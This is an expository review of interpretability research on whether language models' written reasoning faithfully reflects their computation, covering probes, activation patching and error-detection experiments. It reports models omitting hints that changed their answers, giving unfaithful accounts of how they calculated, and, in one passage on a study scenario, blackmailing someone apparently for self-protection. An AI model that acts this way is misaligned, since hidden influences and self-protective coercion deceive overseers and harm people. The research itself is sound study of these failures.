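To test for omission, a researcher can change the prompt and check whether the answer, the written reasoning and the hidden states all change too. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Given a question and several articles, the model writes its reasoning and gives an answer, along with a probability that the answer is right. The researchers also trained a probe to predict from the hidden states whether the answer would be correct.

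They removed one article at a time and made two paired measurements:

- change in stated probability = |probability without the article − original probability|
- change in probe = |probe's estimate without the article − original estimate|

They separately measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed, beyond the usual variation between runs. In 460 of 1,303 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23 per cent), the wording changed no more than it would by chance. In these 107 cases, the probe's estimate still moved by 6.5 points on average, and it moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5 per cent of the time.

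Calling the probe a lie detector claims too much. It estimates whether an answer is right, so its estimate should change whenever the model's confidence does, whatever the reason. It doesn't identify which article caused the change or show that the model concealed anything. The measure of wording is also crude, because replacing "likely" with "unlikely" reverses a conclusion but changes only one word. Each stated probability is an average of only three runs, so some shifts of 5 points may be noise, in which case the written reasoning would have no real change to reflect.

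In their comparison, the probe also correlated more strongly with changes in stated probability than the wording did (0.57 against 0.22), but the probe's figure includes a second experiment in which they added a fake article to the prompt. In that experiment, the model usually cited the fake evidence when it adopted it. It did both in 81 per cent of questions, and adopted the evidence without mentioning it in only 2.5 per cent.

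Results are harder to interpret when only the probe's estimate changes. Suppose the question is which company will win a contract, and the model answers "Northline" with a stated probability of 70 per cent, while the probe's estimate is 66 per cent. A researcher then removes an article about Northline's debts. The model gives the same answer, the same probability and almost the same reasoning, but the probe's estimate rises by 18 points to 84 per cent.

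The model's output hasn't changed, so its written reasoning hasn't left out anything that affected the output. The rise in the probe doesn't establish that the model has become more confident without its reasoning showing it. The hidden states may contain information about the debts that the model doesn't use when it states a probability. The probe may also be reacting to something else, such as a shorter prompt. Removing an irrelevant article of the same length would test this. If the probe still rose by 18 points, the rise would have little to do with Northline's debts.

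The model may settle much of a forecast before it begins to reason. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67 per cent of questions. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test.

### Detecting a hint's effect before the reasoning starts

If an outside influence takes hold that early, a probe might detect it before the model writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer attributed to the model itself, or a tag marking one option as correct. They sorted the responses by comparing each pair of answers:

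| Category | Answer without the hint | Hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B | B |
| Resistant | A | B | A |
| Aligned | B | B | B |

They kept only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint, and trained probes to pick out the motivated ones. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes' AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, questions and type of hint (guessing would give 0.5).

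They then compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the finished reasoning and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. At telling motivated cases from aligned ones, probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes applied afterwards did better. The task is hard for a reader because a model can justify the hinted answer in the same words whether or not it would have chosen that answer without the hint. The probes had also been trained on thousands of labelled examples, and a stronger reader than GPT-5-nano might have done better.

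A successful early prediction doesn't show that the model has already chosen the hinted answer. Hu and colleagues found that rewriting a question mostly changed answers that had only a narrow lead over the alternatives. If hints work the same way, the probes may partly be detecting the model's uncertainty.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried to use probes to read which option the hint had suggested. In one layer of Qwen-3-8B, the probes' accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25 per cent) in the middle, and was 95 per cent near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches an answer. But the hint may have been available to the model throughout, because later tokens can always attend to the prompt. The hinted option could often be read even when the model rejected it, so a successful reading doesn't show that the hint affected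 the answer.

### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that omitting a hint may only make the written reasoning incomplete. They were replying to a 2025 version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. In their tests, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. But for some models, over half of the solutions that omitted it passed another test, in which researchers train the model to forget one written step and check whether its direct answer changes.

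They also sampled many solutions to each question. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 4B had a roughly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 attempts. A model can reach a rate this high while rarely mentioning the hint. If it did so in only 10 per cent of its solutions, it would mention the hint at least once in 16 attempts 81 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81, but someone who read one solution would usually find no mention of it. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in tags or formatting.

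A hint can also influence a model's answer through the written steps without being mentioned in them. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, took 40 solutions in which a reasoning model followed a wrong hint but never mentioned it. They copied the opening sentences of each solution into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish the solution 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. So the hint had affected many small choices, such as which facts to recall. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of course, also appeared 30 per cent less frequently in hinted solutions.

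Barez and colleagues accept that tests based on mentioning hints can overstate unfaithfulness, but they regard any notable amount as a risk. The practical difference for diagnosis is small, because a reader of one of those 40 solutions would find steps that did lead to the answer but no sign of why the model took them.

### Would the model have written that?

Many of these tests insert text the model didn't write into its solution. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited solution may be unlike anything the model would produce, which could make the model's behaviour unpredictable. The answer might then change because the text is strange rather than because the edited step mattered. They cite a 2024 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, and consider the problem unsolved.

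Unnatural edits can also make a step look less important than it is. Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario where models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning. Sentences written by people, by other models, or by the same model in other contexts barely changed how often blackmail occurred. When the researchers instead sampled continuations from the model at the insertion point and picked one with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely.

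This method is harder to apply to arithmetic. A model that reliably calculates 16 − 3 − 4 will almost never write 21 by itself, so there may be no natural version of the error to sample.

Jia and Mu defend unnatural edits on the grounds that models increasingly read text they didn't write, such as search results and other models' output, and it matters whether they repeat the errors in it. They also found that the inserted words reappeared more often in continuations that repeated the error than in those that bypassed it, so the edits weren't merely causing confusion. This is a fair defence, but how a model treats someone else's mistake may not show how it uses its own correct steps.

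The perplexity filter that Ye, Wong and colleagues used only partly solves the problem. It excludes the strangest edits, but perplexity is an average over tokens, so one very unlikely digit in a long solution may barely affect it. Patching avoids part of the problem, because Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane took their hidden states from runs in which the model had written the other name itself. The combination of text and hidden states is still artificial, since the text contains "Brill" while the later layers contain "Morv".

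Even a natural edit may have no effect if other steps contain the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single step had much the same effect as paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler, because the models could usually recover the answer from the remaining steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) allows for this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once after slightly changing the numbers in them. If a solution contains "13 − 4 = 9" and later "so 9 eggs are left", changing the second 9 may have no effect while the first remains. Changing the earlier number too can show whether the later sentence has any influence.

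Models can reason unfaithfully even without edits or hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary pairs of questions and found unfaithful reasoning in 16.3 per cent of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7 per cent for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3 per cent for DeepSeek R1. They also documented silent corrections, in which a model fixes an error without mentioning it. In an illustration from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, when it adds up the sides.

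### Faithful accounts of wrong procedures

The triangle shows why an unfaithful step doesn't prove that the model used a wrong procedure. The written 16 is wrong, but some other part of the computation must have supplied the right length. Barez and colleagues give another example, taken from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough lookup, along the lines of "something near 36 plus something near 60", with more exact addition. This method works, but when asked how it had done the sum, the model gave an unfaithful description, saying that it had carried digits in the usual way.

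The reverse can happen in the duck problem. Suppose the model writes that the five small eggs can't be sold, calculates 16 − 3 − 4 − 5 = 4 and answers 8. A researcher changes the sentence to say that the small eggs can be sold, lets the model continue, and gets 18. Patching the hidden states over that sentence also changes the answer to 18. Together, these results would be good evidence that the answer depended on the stated reason. The reasoning would be faithful in that respect but still wrong, and the error would look like a recognition failure.

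Suppose the model writes that egg size doesn't matter but still answers 8. That written sentence is consistent with two kinds of failure. If it is faithful, the model represented the clause correctly and the five entered the calculation some other way, which is a procedure failure. If it is unfaithful, the model may have represented the small eggs as unsellable all along, which is a recognition failure.

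## What does it mean when a failed run contains the right answer?

A model whose failed run contains the right answer didn't necessarily work it out and then ignore it. Suppose a model answers 8 to the duck problem. A probe might still read the correct answer, 18, from its hidden states, or a researcher might copy one of those states into a new run and get 18. In the second case, the new run may have computed the answer itself.

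Information can be present in the hidden states without being used in the run that produced them. Patching adds a third category, recoverable answers, which the model gives under some intervention. An answer can be recoverable without being present, because the intervention may start a new calculation.

### The right digit behind a wrong one

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for correct answers that were present in a model but unused, in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the correct total. The probes were over 90 per cent accurate in the last layers, although the model got that digit wrong in half of the sums. The probes must therefore have predicted the correct digit in at least 80 per cent of the sums the model got wrong, even if they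 were right on every sum the model got right.

The probes might have been doing the addition themselves. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the two input numbers at layer 5, where they were 88 to 100 per cent accurate on each digit. Probes could read the correct total only in much later layers, so having the inputs available wasn't enough for a probe to add them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine a partial, noisy result that the model has already computed.

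*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar finding for cases where a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A probe on the last layer still identified the correct value 73.9 per cent of the time, and the paper describes this information as "present but not used". But the last hidden state determines every candidate's score, so the correct value may have contributed to the output and scored a close second.

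### One hidden state from a written solution

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used patching instead of probes in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 per cent of GSM8K problems with a chain of thought but only 8.7 per cent when told to give just the number. The researchers saved the hidden state at every token of the written solution, at every second layer. They then ran the direct-answer prompt for the same problem and replaced the state at its last token with one saved state from the same layer. The model then generated up to 400 more tokens.

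At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5 per cent of problems in Llama and 99.7 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. This test is easy to pass because only one patch has to succeed, and a typical Llama solution of about 170 tokens allows some 2,700.

The success rates of individual patches are more informative. In Llama they averaged about 20 per cent in the early layers and 30 per cent in the middle and late ones. States from the first quarter of a solution worked 34 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for the last quarter. Verbs had the highest success rate, at 42 per cent, while the rate for numbers going into a calculation was only 13 per cent.

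Llama's written solution was wrong for 211 problems, and all but six of these had at least one successful patch. In one problem, Imma feeds each of her three cats 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. The written solution counted only one cat and answered 6 days. When the researchers patched in the state over the word "need", the model counted all three and answered 2 days. But successful patches were much rarer in failed solutions, where a median of 8.1 per cent of patches succeeded.

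### A stored answer or a new attempt?

The patched model still has the whole question in front of it and room to write out a solution. What it writes suggests that it often solves the problem again:

| What Llama wrote after the patch | Patches that gave the right answer |
|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One short step | 36.6% |
| Only a final answer | 10.8% |

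When the patched model gave only an answer, it did little better than the 8.7 per cent it scored without a patch, though the comparison is rough because one figure is a share of patches and the other a share of problems. If the states usually contained a finished answer, the patched model should have scored much higher.

The advantage of early tokens fits the same explanation. When the model had enough room to write, patching from a single well-chosen early position and layer solved up to 80 per cent of problems, close to the model's ordinary score with a chain of thought. The written solution has barely begun at that position, so the donor state may mostly cue the model to reason in writing, which the direct-answer prompt had suppressed.

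Another rescued problem asks how many jellyfish five springs create in 4 hours if each makes one per second. The failed solution calculated 60 × 60 × 4 as 144,000 instead of 14,400 and ended with 720,000. The patch that rescued it came from the first of Llama's 32 layers, over part of the word "jellyfish", and the model then wrote a single equation with the correct result, 72,000. A state that has passed through only one layer is very unlikely to contain that number. The two examples also show that we can't tell from a rescue what kind of error was made, since the earlier solution had left out a quantity and this one had made an arithmetic slip.

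Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether any disturbance would produce the right answer. In about 65,000 successful patches, they replaced each state with a random vector of the same length, and 20.7 per cent still gave the right answer. So the content of the state matters in most cases, but that content could be a general cue rather than information about the particular problem. Patching in a state from the solution to a different problem would help show which it is.

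### Directions that depend on the answer key

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about film titles. They patched states from three late layers and labelled each state by whether it led to the right answer. In the layers they chose for their main results, an average of 17 per cent of states led to the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. Part of Qwen's higher figure comes from tasks with only two possible answers, where 46 per cent of its patches succeeded.

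Linear probes could distinguish the states that worked from those that didn't, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. A state's position in the solution explains little of this, since control probes given only the success rate at each position scored about 0.55 and 0.53. Probes trained on one task also did somewhat better than chance on others (0.66 and 0.63), so some of the difference is shared across tasks. But these scores pool states from many questions, so a probe could score well by separating questions where many patches work from those where few do, even if it couldn't distinguish between states within one solution.

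Mehrafarin and Konstas then tried to improve direct answers. For each question, they averaged the states that had worked and the states that had failed, and combined the two averages:

direction = average of working states − 0.5 × average of failed states

Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point in this direction.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy | Average tokens written |
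|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 46% | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% | 197 and 245 |
| Question's own direction | 85% | 86% | 19 |
| Average of the question's failed states | 9% | 16% | 4 and 6 |
| One direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% | 8 and 15 |

The gain from a question's own direction is large, but building that direction requires the correct answer. The researchers must generate the full solution, patch in its states one by one and check each result against the answer key. On true-or-false questions, this may just select states that favour "True" whenever "True" is correct. Both models scored 100 per cent on one such task, writing only two or three tokens. On GSM8K, Llama wrote an average of 39 tokens, often a short calculation, so the direction did more there than supply an answer.

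None of this yet helps with new questions. Average accuracy barely changed with either a single direction for each task or a direction that a trained model predicted from the prompt. The main exceptions were two arithmetic tasks. On GSM8K, the single direction raised accuracy from 9 to 32 per cent in Llama and from 20 to 44 per cent in Qwen, which supports the idea that a patch works partly as a general cue to calculate.

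### Predicting failure from the first step

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models detect their own errors but don't reveal them. They trained a probe to predict from Qwen2.5-3B's hidden states whether its solution to a competition maths problem would be wrong. After only the first written step, the probe had an AUROC of 0.787. This comes from 89 solutions, so the uncertainty range is wide (0.634 to 0.840).

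A classifier given only the text of the first step scored 0.590. When asked to rate its confidence out of 5, the model rated its wrong solutions 4.55 on average and its correct ones 4.87. Yuan and colleagues treat the gap of about 0.20 between the probe and the text classifier as a measure of concealment.

The text classifier is a weak baseline because it works from word frequencies and can't check whether a calculation makes sense. In one wrong solution, 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the model finds the weekly total by multiplying 260 by 30 instead of 7. Anyone can see that mistake by reading the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger text classifier on complete solutions from two larger Qwen3 models, using features such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks.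 This classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77, while the paper's probe scored 0.81 on both models.

The first-step comparison is also unequal because the text classifier received the step without the question, whereas the hidden state at that step can contain information from both. The probe may therefore have detected that the problem was hard.

### A hard problem or a particular mistake?

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose a model gets the duck problem right in nine of ten attempts and a much harder problem right in two of ten. A probe gives every duck attempt a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the harder problem 0.2. Its AUROC over all twenty attempts is 0.85, even though it can't distinguish a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same problem.

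The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Each compared pair has one correct and one wrong attempt, and λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, 25 of the 99 pairs are of this kind, and the probe scores exactly 0.5 on them. If researchers collect only one attempt per problem, λ is 0, and even a perfect score can't show that the probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

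Bulut found the same pattern in real data. A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the solution being judged scored 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. He also reconstructed a published method for predicting success early. It scored 0.849 overall after four tokens, but 0.496 among solutions to the same problem, which is no better than guessing.

Yuan and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, but they applied their probes to complete solutions. They generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and used the problems with both right and wrong solutions, which left 13 to 24 problems for each comparison. Error scores were 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for the wrong solutions in three models, but only 0.13 higher in Qwen2.5-14B. This is some evidence that the probes respond to the failure of a particular attempt by the end of a solution, when the mistake may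 already be in the text. It doesn't show that they do so after the first step.

There may still be early signals of whether a particular attempt will succeed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass information through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, the models' hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they could separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Bulut's test of early signals was also too small to exclude a moderate effect.

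### Is the signal diagnostic or causal?

Yuan and colleagues tried to use their probe to correct errors, with little success:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the probe's error direction while the model writes | 53% → 47–56% | 60% → 60–64% |
| Let the probe choose among 12 solutions | 62%, against 75% by majority vote | 70%, against 75% by majority vote |
| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
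| Replace hidden states with those from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Blend the two sets of states equally | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

They conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates errors but doesn't affect the computation. This may be right, but the experiments don't settle it. Using the signal to choose among solutions and ask for revisions tests whether it is useful, not whether it affects the computation. The collapse to 0 per cent shows that blending the states broke the model, so it gives little evidence of what the signal does in a working one.

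The subtraction test is more relevant, but it may have removed the wrong direction. Yuan and colleagues took the direction from the probe's weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that the weights of their own probes pointed far from the difference between the two groups of states, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen (1 would mean the same direction). A probe can use part of its weights to cancel noise, so subtracting them may not remove what separates right from wrong. Subtracting the error direction did raise accuracy in one case, from 33 to 47 per cent on problems that Qwen2.5-7B sometimes solved, but there were so few problems that this could easily be chance.

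An error signal was useful in a simpler setting, word problems that needed only addition. Sun and colleagues used their probes to flag suspect steps, then asked the model to redo them. This corrected up to 11 per cent of the wrong steps and made none of the correct ones wrong.

### When does a solution become unrecoverable?

Subhnil and colleagues divided wrong solutions by whether the model could still have reached the right answer. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems and split each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. At about every second step, they stopped the solution and sampled 8 or 16 new continuations. The table gives the results for the larger model. A "miss" is a wrong solution that a probe trained to predict correctness rated at least 50 per cent likely to be right.

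| Type of failure | Do continuations reach the right answer? | Share of wrong solutions | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Almost never, even from the question alone | 53% | 80% |
| PIT | At first, but almost never after a certain step | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | Sometimes, at every point tested | 9% | 47% |

To find the step where recovery is lost, they calculate each step's best reachable value, which is the highest success rate at that step or any later one tested. Recovery is lost at the first step where this value is 0.1 or less. Suppose that 5, 0, 3, 0 and 0 of 8 continuations succeed at steps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The best reachable value at step 2 is still 3/8 because of the successes at step 4, so recovery isn't lost until step 6, where the value falls to 0.

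The first mistake may come before this step, since a model can make an error and later correct it. The hidden states may also still be useful as donors after the model loses the ability to recover. Mehrafarin and colleagues moved states into a fresh prompt without the mistaken text, whereas Subhnil and colleagues made the model continue from that text.

The probe's misses don't clearly show what the model represents. The probe usually scored PITs higher than near misses (AUROC 0.76). A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations and applied to the same hidden states, tended to score PITs lower than near misses (AUROC 0.40). The two probes also differed in other parts of their training, so the labels alone may not explain the reversal.

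Subhnil and colleagues found that probes were no better at finding the step where recovery is lost than a rule that ignores the hidden states and always guesses the same fraction of the way through a solution, usually late. In the smaller model, a probe trained to locate this step came within two steps of it 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.9 per cent for the rule. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 points under one training setting, so the hidden states may contain some information about the location that the length of the solution doesn't.

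Noisy labels may have hidden more of it. The researchers estimated each success rate from few continuations, and a second round of sampling changed the type of failure for 84 of 815 solutions. In about half of the solutions, the hidden state they used for the final step also came from an earlier step. Searching with sampled continuations came within two steps of the correct location 80.4 per cent of the time, but the search used the same success rates that had defined that location.

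## Could internal evidence separate failures of recognition from failures of procedure?

Internal evidence could separate the two kinds of failure if several tests gave consistent results on the same failed runs. None of the studies described so far ran all the necessary tests together, but most of the tests appear in at least one study. The design below uses a model that answers 8 to the duck problem when five eggs are smaller than average and 18 when five eggs have speckles.

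### Four tests and their predictions

- A relevance probe reads the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model starts solving, and predicts whether the answer requires the five eggs.
- An early patch takes the model's early representation of the clause from the speckled run and copies it into the failed run.
- An expression prompt keeps the story but adds the correct expression, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
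- A calculation patch corrects how the model fetches and combines the numbers without changing its operation plan.

| Test | Model misread the clause | Model read it correctly but formed a wrong plan | Model formed the right plan but carried it out badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance probe | Five eggs required | Not required | Not required |
| Early patch | Answer becomes 18 | Stays wrong | Stays wrong |
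| Expression prompt | Answer becomes 18 | Answer becomes 18 | Stays wrong |
| Calculation patch | Stays wrong | Stays wrong | Answer becomes 18 |

If the model represents the small eggs as unsellable, correcting that reading should give 18. The prompt should also give 18, because with it the model no longer depends on its own reading. Correcting the calculation should change nothing, since 8 is already the right value for the model's plan.

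If the model has the right plan but an attention head copies the five into the calculation, only the calculation patch should help, because the model already has the reading that the early patch supplies and the plan that the prompt supplies. If the model reads the clause correctly but still plans to subtract the five, only the prompt should help.

Both patches are harder to set up than they look in the table. Copying whole hidden states, as Qu and Gomes did, replaces everything the model took from the clause, including the word "smaller". If that word directly causes an attention head to retrieve the five, the early patch will also repair a procedure failure.

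A better patch would change only the part of the state that encodes relevance. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examine a method that could do this, called distributed alignment search. It learns to split a hidden state into parts that stand for different variables, then swaps one part between runs:

new state = failed run's state outside the chosen part + donor's state inside it

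A researcher could train the split on stories in which five eggs either break or have speckles. Swapping in the relevant part from a broken-egg story should change the answer from 18 to 8, and the reverse swap should change it from 8 to 18.

The calculation patch needs a different donor, because the speckled run may already contain 9 or 18 by that stage, and copying either could correct any failure. One option is to copy only the attention weights, not the information at the positions they select. In a speckled story with 20 eggs, heads that work properly should attend to 20, 3, 4 and 2 and ignore the five. Copying their weights into the failed run would direct its heads to 16, 3, 4 and 2 without copying the donor's answer, 26. This wouldn't correct an arithmetic slip, and it might also repair some misreadings if the model drops a subtraction when it can't find the number.

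Another weakness of the prompt is that once the expression is written out, the model no longer has to hold the plan in its hidden states. This might help it reach 18 even if its plan was already right, so an answer that stays wrong is more informative than one that becomes 18.

### Sorting 100 invented failures

Imagine that a researcher runs all four tests on 100 failures and gets the results below. All the numbers are invented.

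| Failures | Does the probe say the five eggs are required? | Early patch | Expression prompt | Calculation patch | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Yes | 18 | 18 | Wrong | Misread clause |
| 15 | No | Wrong | 18 | Wrong | Wrong plan |
| 18 | No | Wrong | Wrong | 18 | Right plan, carried out badly |
| 14 | Yes in 8, no in 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 | Ambiguous |
| 11 | No | 18 | 18 | Wrong | Ambiguous |
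| 8 | Yes in 4, no in 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Ambiguous |

Of the 100 failures, 67 match a predicted pattern. Errors in the tests could explain the other 33. If each of the four tests gave a wrong result 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent of failures would show the pattern that fits their cause.

In the 14 failures that every intervention repairs, the wrong answer may have had only a narrow lead. Even doubling random heads corrected some of Qu and Gomes's NoOp failures. A researcher could apply random patches of the same size and set aside any failures that those also repair.

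In the 11 failures, the model misread the clause if the probe is wrong, but it had a wrong plan if the early patch worked only because it removed the word "smaller". Repeating the test with a patch that changes only relevance would help decide between these explanations.

The 8 failures that nothing repairs may have two faults at once, such as a misread clause and an arithmetic slip. Applying both patches together would test this. If the answer is still wrong, the patches may not work on those runs.

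### Is choosing the wrong operation a failure of recognition?

The 15 failures with a correct reading and a wrong plan could count as either kind. They are procedure failures if recognition only requires the model to represent the relevant quantities and relations, but recognition failures if it also includes turning the story into an expression, as formulation does for Cheng and colleagues. Of the 67 sorted failures, the first definition counts 34 as recognition and 33 as procedure, while the second counts 49 and 18.

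The choice of definition matters only when the model has read the story correctly. Suppose the tide carries off some of a collector's seashells, but the model adds them to the total because it represented the tide as bringing shells in. The model has misread a relation, and this is a recognition failure under both definitions.

The order of steps in written solutions gives some reason to group planning with recognition. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) sorts written reasoning into episodes such as reading, analysing, planning and implementing, and finds that the first three dominate the beginning while implementing peaks later. But the planning episodes consist largely of directives such as "calculate", which commit the model to a particular method. The order of the text also may not match the order of the internal computation.

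Qu and Gomes avoid the choice by treating planning as a separate stage, so even if they are right that NoOp clauses corrupt the plan, this doesn't settle whether the model misjudged what the problem required. Reporting misreadings, wrong plans and faulty calculations separately lets readers apply either definition.

### Why one successful repair isn't enough

The early patch repaired 42 of the 46 invented failures in which the probe classified the five eggs as required, but only 17 of the other 54. This could mean that the 46 were mostly recognition failures, or just that they were easier to repair by any means. The calculation patch helps to distinguish these explanations:

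| Probe's classification of the five eggs | Failures | Repaired by early patch | Repaired by calculation patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 46 | 42 (91%) | 8 (17%) |
| Not required | 54 | 17 (31%) | 24 (44%) |

The calculation patch worked better on the other group. If the 46 failures were simply easier to repair, both patches should have worked better on them. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which each patch works better on a different group, a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which lesions in Broca's area impair speech production and lesions in Wernicke's area impair comprehension.

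Researchers have to group the failures using the probe or some other measure independent of the patch. If they defined recognition failures as those that the early patch repairs, the patch would separate the groups perfectly, but only by definition.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has separate modules. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a reading network, built by Plaut in 1995, that had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words and benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it. Damaging those connections mainly impaired the reading of concrete words, while damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired the reading of abstract ones.

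*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with only one mechanism, and attributes them to extremes of normal variation in performance. Someone who tries enough interventions will eventually find two that seem to work on opposite groups. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that researchers have to judge each case on its merits, alongside other evidence. For the duck problem, this means choosing the probe and both patches before testing them on new failures. The result would support the limited claim that recognition and procedure can fail separately, which doesn't require separate modules.

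Existing studies contain parts of this test, but in different models. Ye and colleagues probed for necessary quantities, Qu and Gomes patched into failed runs, and Cheng and colleagues scored formulation and arithmetic separately. None of these teams had an intervention that repaired procedure failures without also repairing recognition failures.

Qu and Gomes came closer to a double dissociation by causing errors instead of repairing them. Ablating the attention heads they chose mostly produced planning failures. To complete the dissociation, they would need to choose a second set of components whose ablation disrupts the arithmetic but leaves the plan intact.

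The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) identified in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* are good candidates. That study included Llama3-70B, a close relative of the model that Qu and Gomes used. A researcher could ablate each set in turn and score the model's answers to the same problems for correct expressions and correct calculations.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a related double dissociation within language models, in which one part of the hidden state controls the value a model reports and another controls the value it reasons with. Simple patches at a single place failed, so the researchers used distributed alignment search to find the two parts. If the duck problem works the same way, asking the model whether the small eggs can be sold may test a different part of its state from the one it calculates with.

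### Does recognition feed a single procedure?

The four tests assume that a model works out what a problem requires and passes the result to one general procedure. But *Reasoning Compartmentalization* (ICML 2026) found that logically identical problems can follow largely separate routes inside a model. When the same problem was written in an abstract formal language and in ordinary language, the two versions activated largely separate internal representations, and training on one helped little with the other. The models were also consistently less accurate on the ordinary-language versions.

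Training the models to translate verbal problems into formal ones greatly improved their accuracy, but the two sets of representations stayed distinct. After intervening on the models' activations, the researchers concluded that the improvement came from better routing between the two pathways rather than from the pathways merging.

This creates a problem for the expression prompt. If a model answers 18 when given (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, the formula may have switched it to a formal pathway that works. The original error could then have come from how the model carries out verbal problems, even though a researcher using the table would diagnose a misread clause or a wrong plan. To check, the researcher could also supply the missing information in words, by adding that small eggs sell for the same price as the others. If only the formula helps, a fault in the verbal procedure becomes more likely.

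Other evidence on separate pathways is mixed. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* used a classifier that distinguishes language from arithmetic, and the classifier grouped word problems with language at every layer. This gives no sign that representations move from a language region to an arithmetic one, although a state's position doesn't show which components use it.

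*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes the extreme case, where a model learns the same structure independently for each form it takes. However, Lin (2026) reports substantial gains from training models on symbolic problems and then on verbal ones. This suggests that some learning transfers, but the gains could occur without shared representations.

A model may do even simple arithmetic with many separate rules rather than a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues gave four models arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 and traced the answers to MLPs in the middle and late layers. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (individual MLP units) per layer, or 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to explain most of its performance. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One, for example, becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180,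 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many such neurons each raise its score a little.

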